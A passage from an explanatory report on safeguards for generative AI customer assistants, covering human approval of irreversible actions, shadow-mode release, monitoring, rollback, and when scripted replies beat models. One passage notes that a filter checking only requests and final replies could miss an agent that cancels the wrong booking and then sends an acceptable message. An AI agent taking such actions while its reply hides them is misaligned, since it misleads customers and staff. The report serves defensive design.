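Longer explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations of an AI's advice don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to answers that are harder to check. The airline could therefore show reviewers the fare, the booking date and the relevant policy line instead of the assistant's reasoning.

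### Approval before irreversible actions

The airline makes better use of reviewers' time if they check only actions it may not be able to undo, such as cancelling a seat on a full flight.

The approval step has to be in the code that performs the cancellation. Uber's filter checks requests and final replies, but not the actions an agent takes in between. An agent could cancel the wrong booking and then send an acceptable message about it.

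The approval screen also has to show facts from the booking system. If it listed the passengers' names, the customer with two Lisbon bookings would probably notice that the assistant was about to cancel her parents' flight. A staff member who saw only the assistant's summary could miss the mistake.

People click through approval screens they see too often, so making an action reversible is better where possible. The airline could hold a cancelled seat for an hour before releasing it, and Railway could have kept PocketOS's data for a few days after the delete command. Both measures work even if nobody reads the screen, although the airline may lose some sales by holding seats.

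### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Changes to the system, including its safeguards, need safeguards too. At Uber, a new version of a filter's rules first runs in shadow mode, where it is applied to a sample of real traffic but its decisions have no effect. Pal and colleagues compare these decisions with the current version's. If the new version passes, they apply it to limited traffic, and a person has to approve it before it goes live. They keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

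An airline could release a new prompt in the same way, but a small trial can miss rare failures. If 5% of customers get the new prompt for a week, the trial will cover about 1,170 conversations. A new fault that affects 1 in 1,000 conversations has about a 31% chance of not appearing in that trial.

Monitoring has to continue after that. Pal and colleagues warn that the share of messages a filter blocks doesn't show how many it blocked wrongly. Someone has to check a sample of both blocked and approved messages. The airline can check refund amounts more easily, because code can recalculate every refund overnight and list those that don't match.

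Rollback limits how long a fault lasts. The airline can restore an old prompt in minutes, but only the provider can restore an old model. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do so for GPT-4o. Neither rollback recovers a cancelled seat or corrects what customers have already read.

### When a script is the better choice

Each safeguard gives up some of the benefits of using a generative model:

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Main cost |
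|---|---|---|
| Approved replies and coded rules | Wording and calculations that staff have checked | No automatic answer to unusual requests |
| Constrained decoding | A valid format | Lower accuracy with some models |
| Filter | None, though it usually stops many bad answers | Good answers blocked and a short delay |
| Calibrated abstention | A limit on the error rate while requests stay similar | Fewer answers, and several model runs for each |
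| Human review | None | Much of the time and money saved |
| Monitoring and rollback | None | Staff time, and harm before anyone notices |

Generative AI adds little to a routine refund, because customers want the right amount and gain nothing from new wording each time. With a script, an airline can test every possible outcome and delete any sentence that turns out to be wrong. But scripts handle unusual requests poorly, so a customer with a question about a volcanic eruption will either wait for a person or give up.

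The airline can choose roughly by comparing the cost of those requests with the cost of harmful answers. If staff cost €5 per conversation and a harmful answer costs €100, letting the model answer is cheaper if it gives a harmful answer in fewer than 5% of conversations. A good assistant should stay below that rate even on unusual refund questions, so using only scripted replies may be too cautious. The airline could use approved replies for ordinary refunds and let the model write the rest, with code still supplying every amount.

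If each harmful answer costs €10,000, the medication adviser would have to give one in fewer than 1 in 2,000 conversations. To show that it does, its maker would need about 6,000 representative, correctly marked tests with no harmful answers. Until then, a script written by pharmacists, with a phone number for questions it doesn't cover, is the better product.
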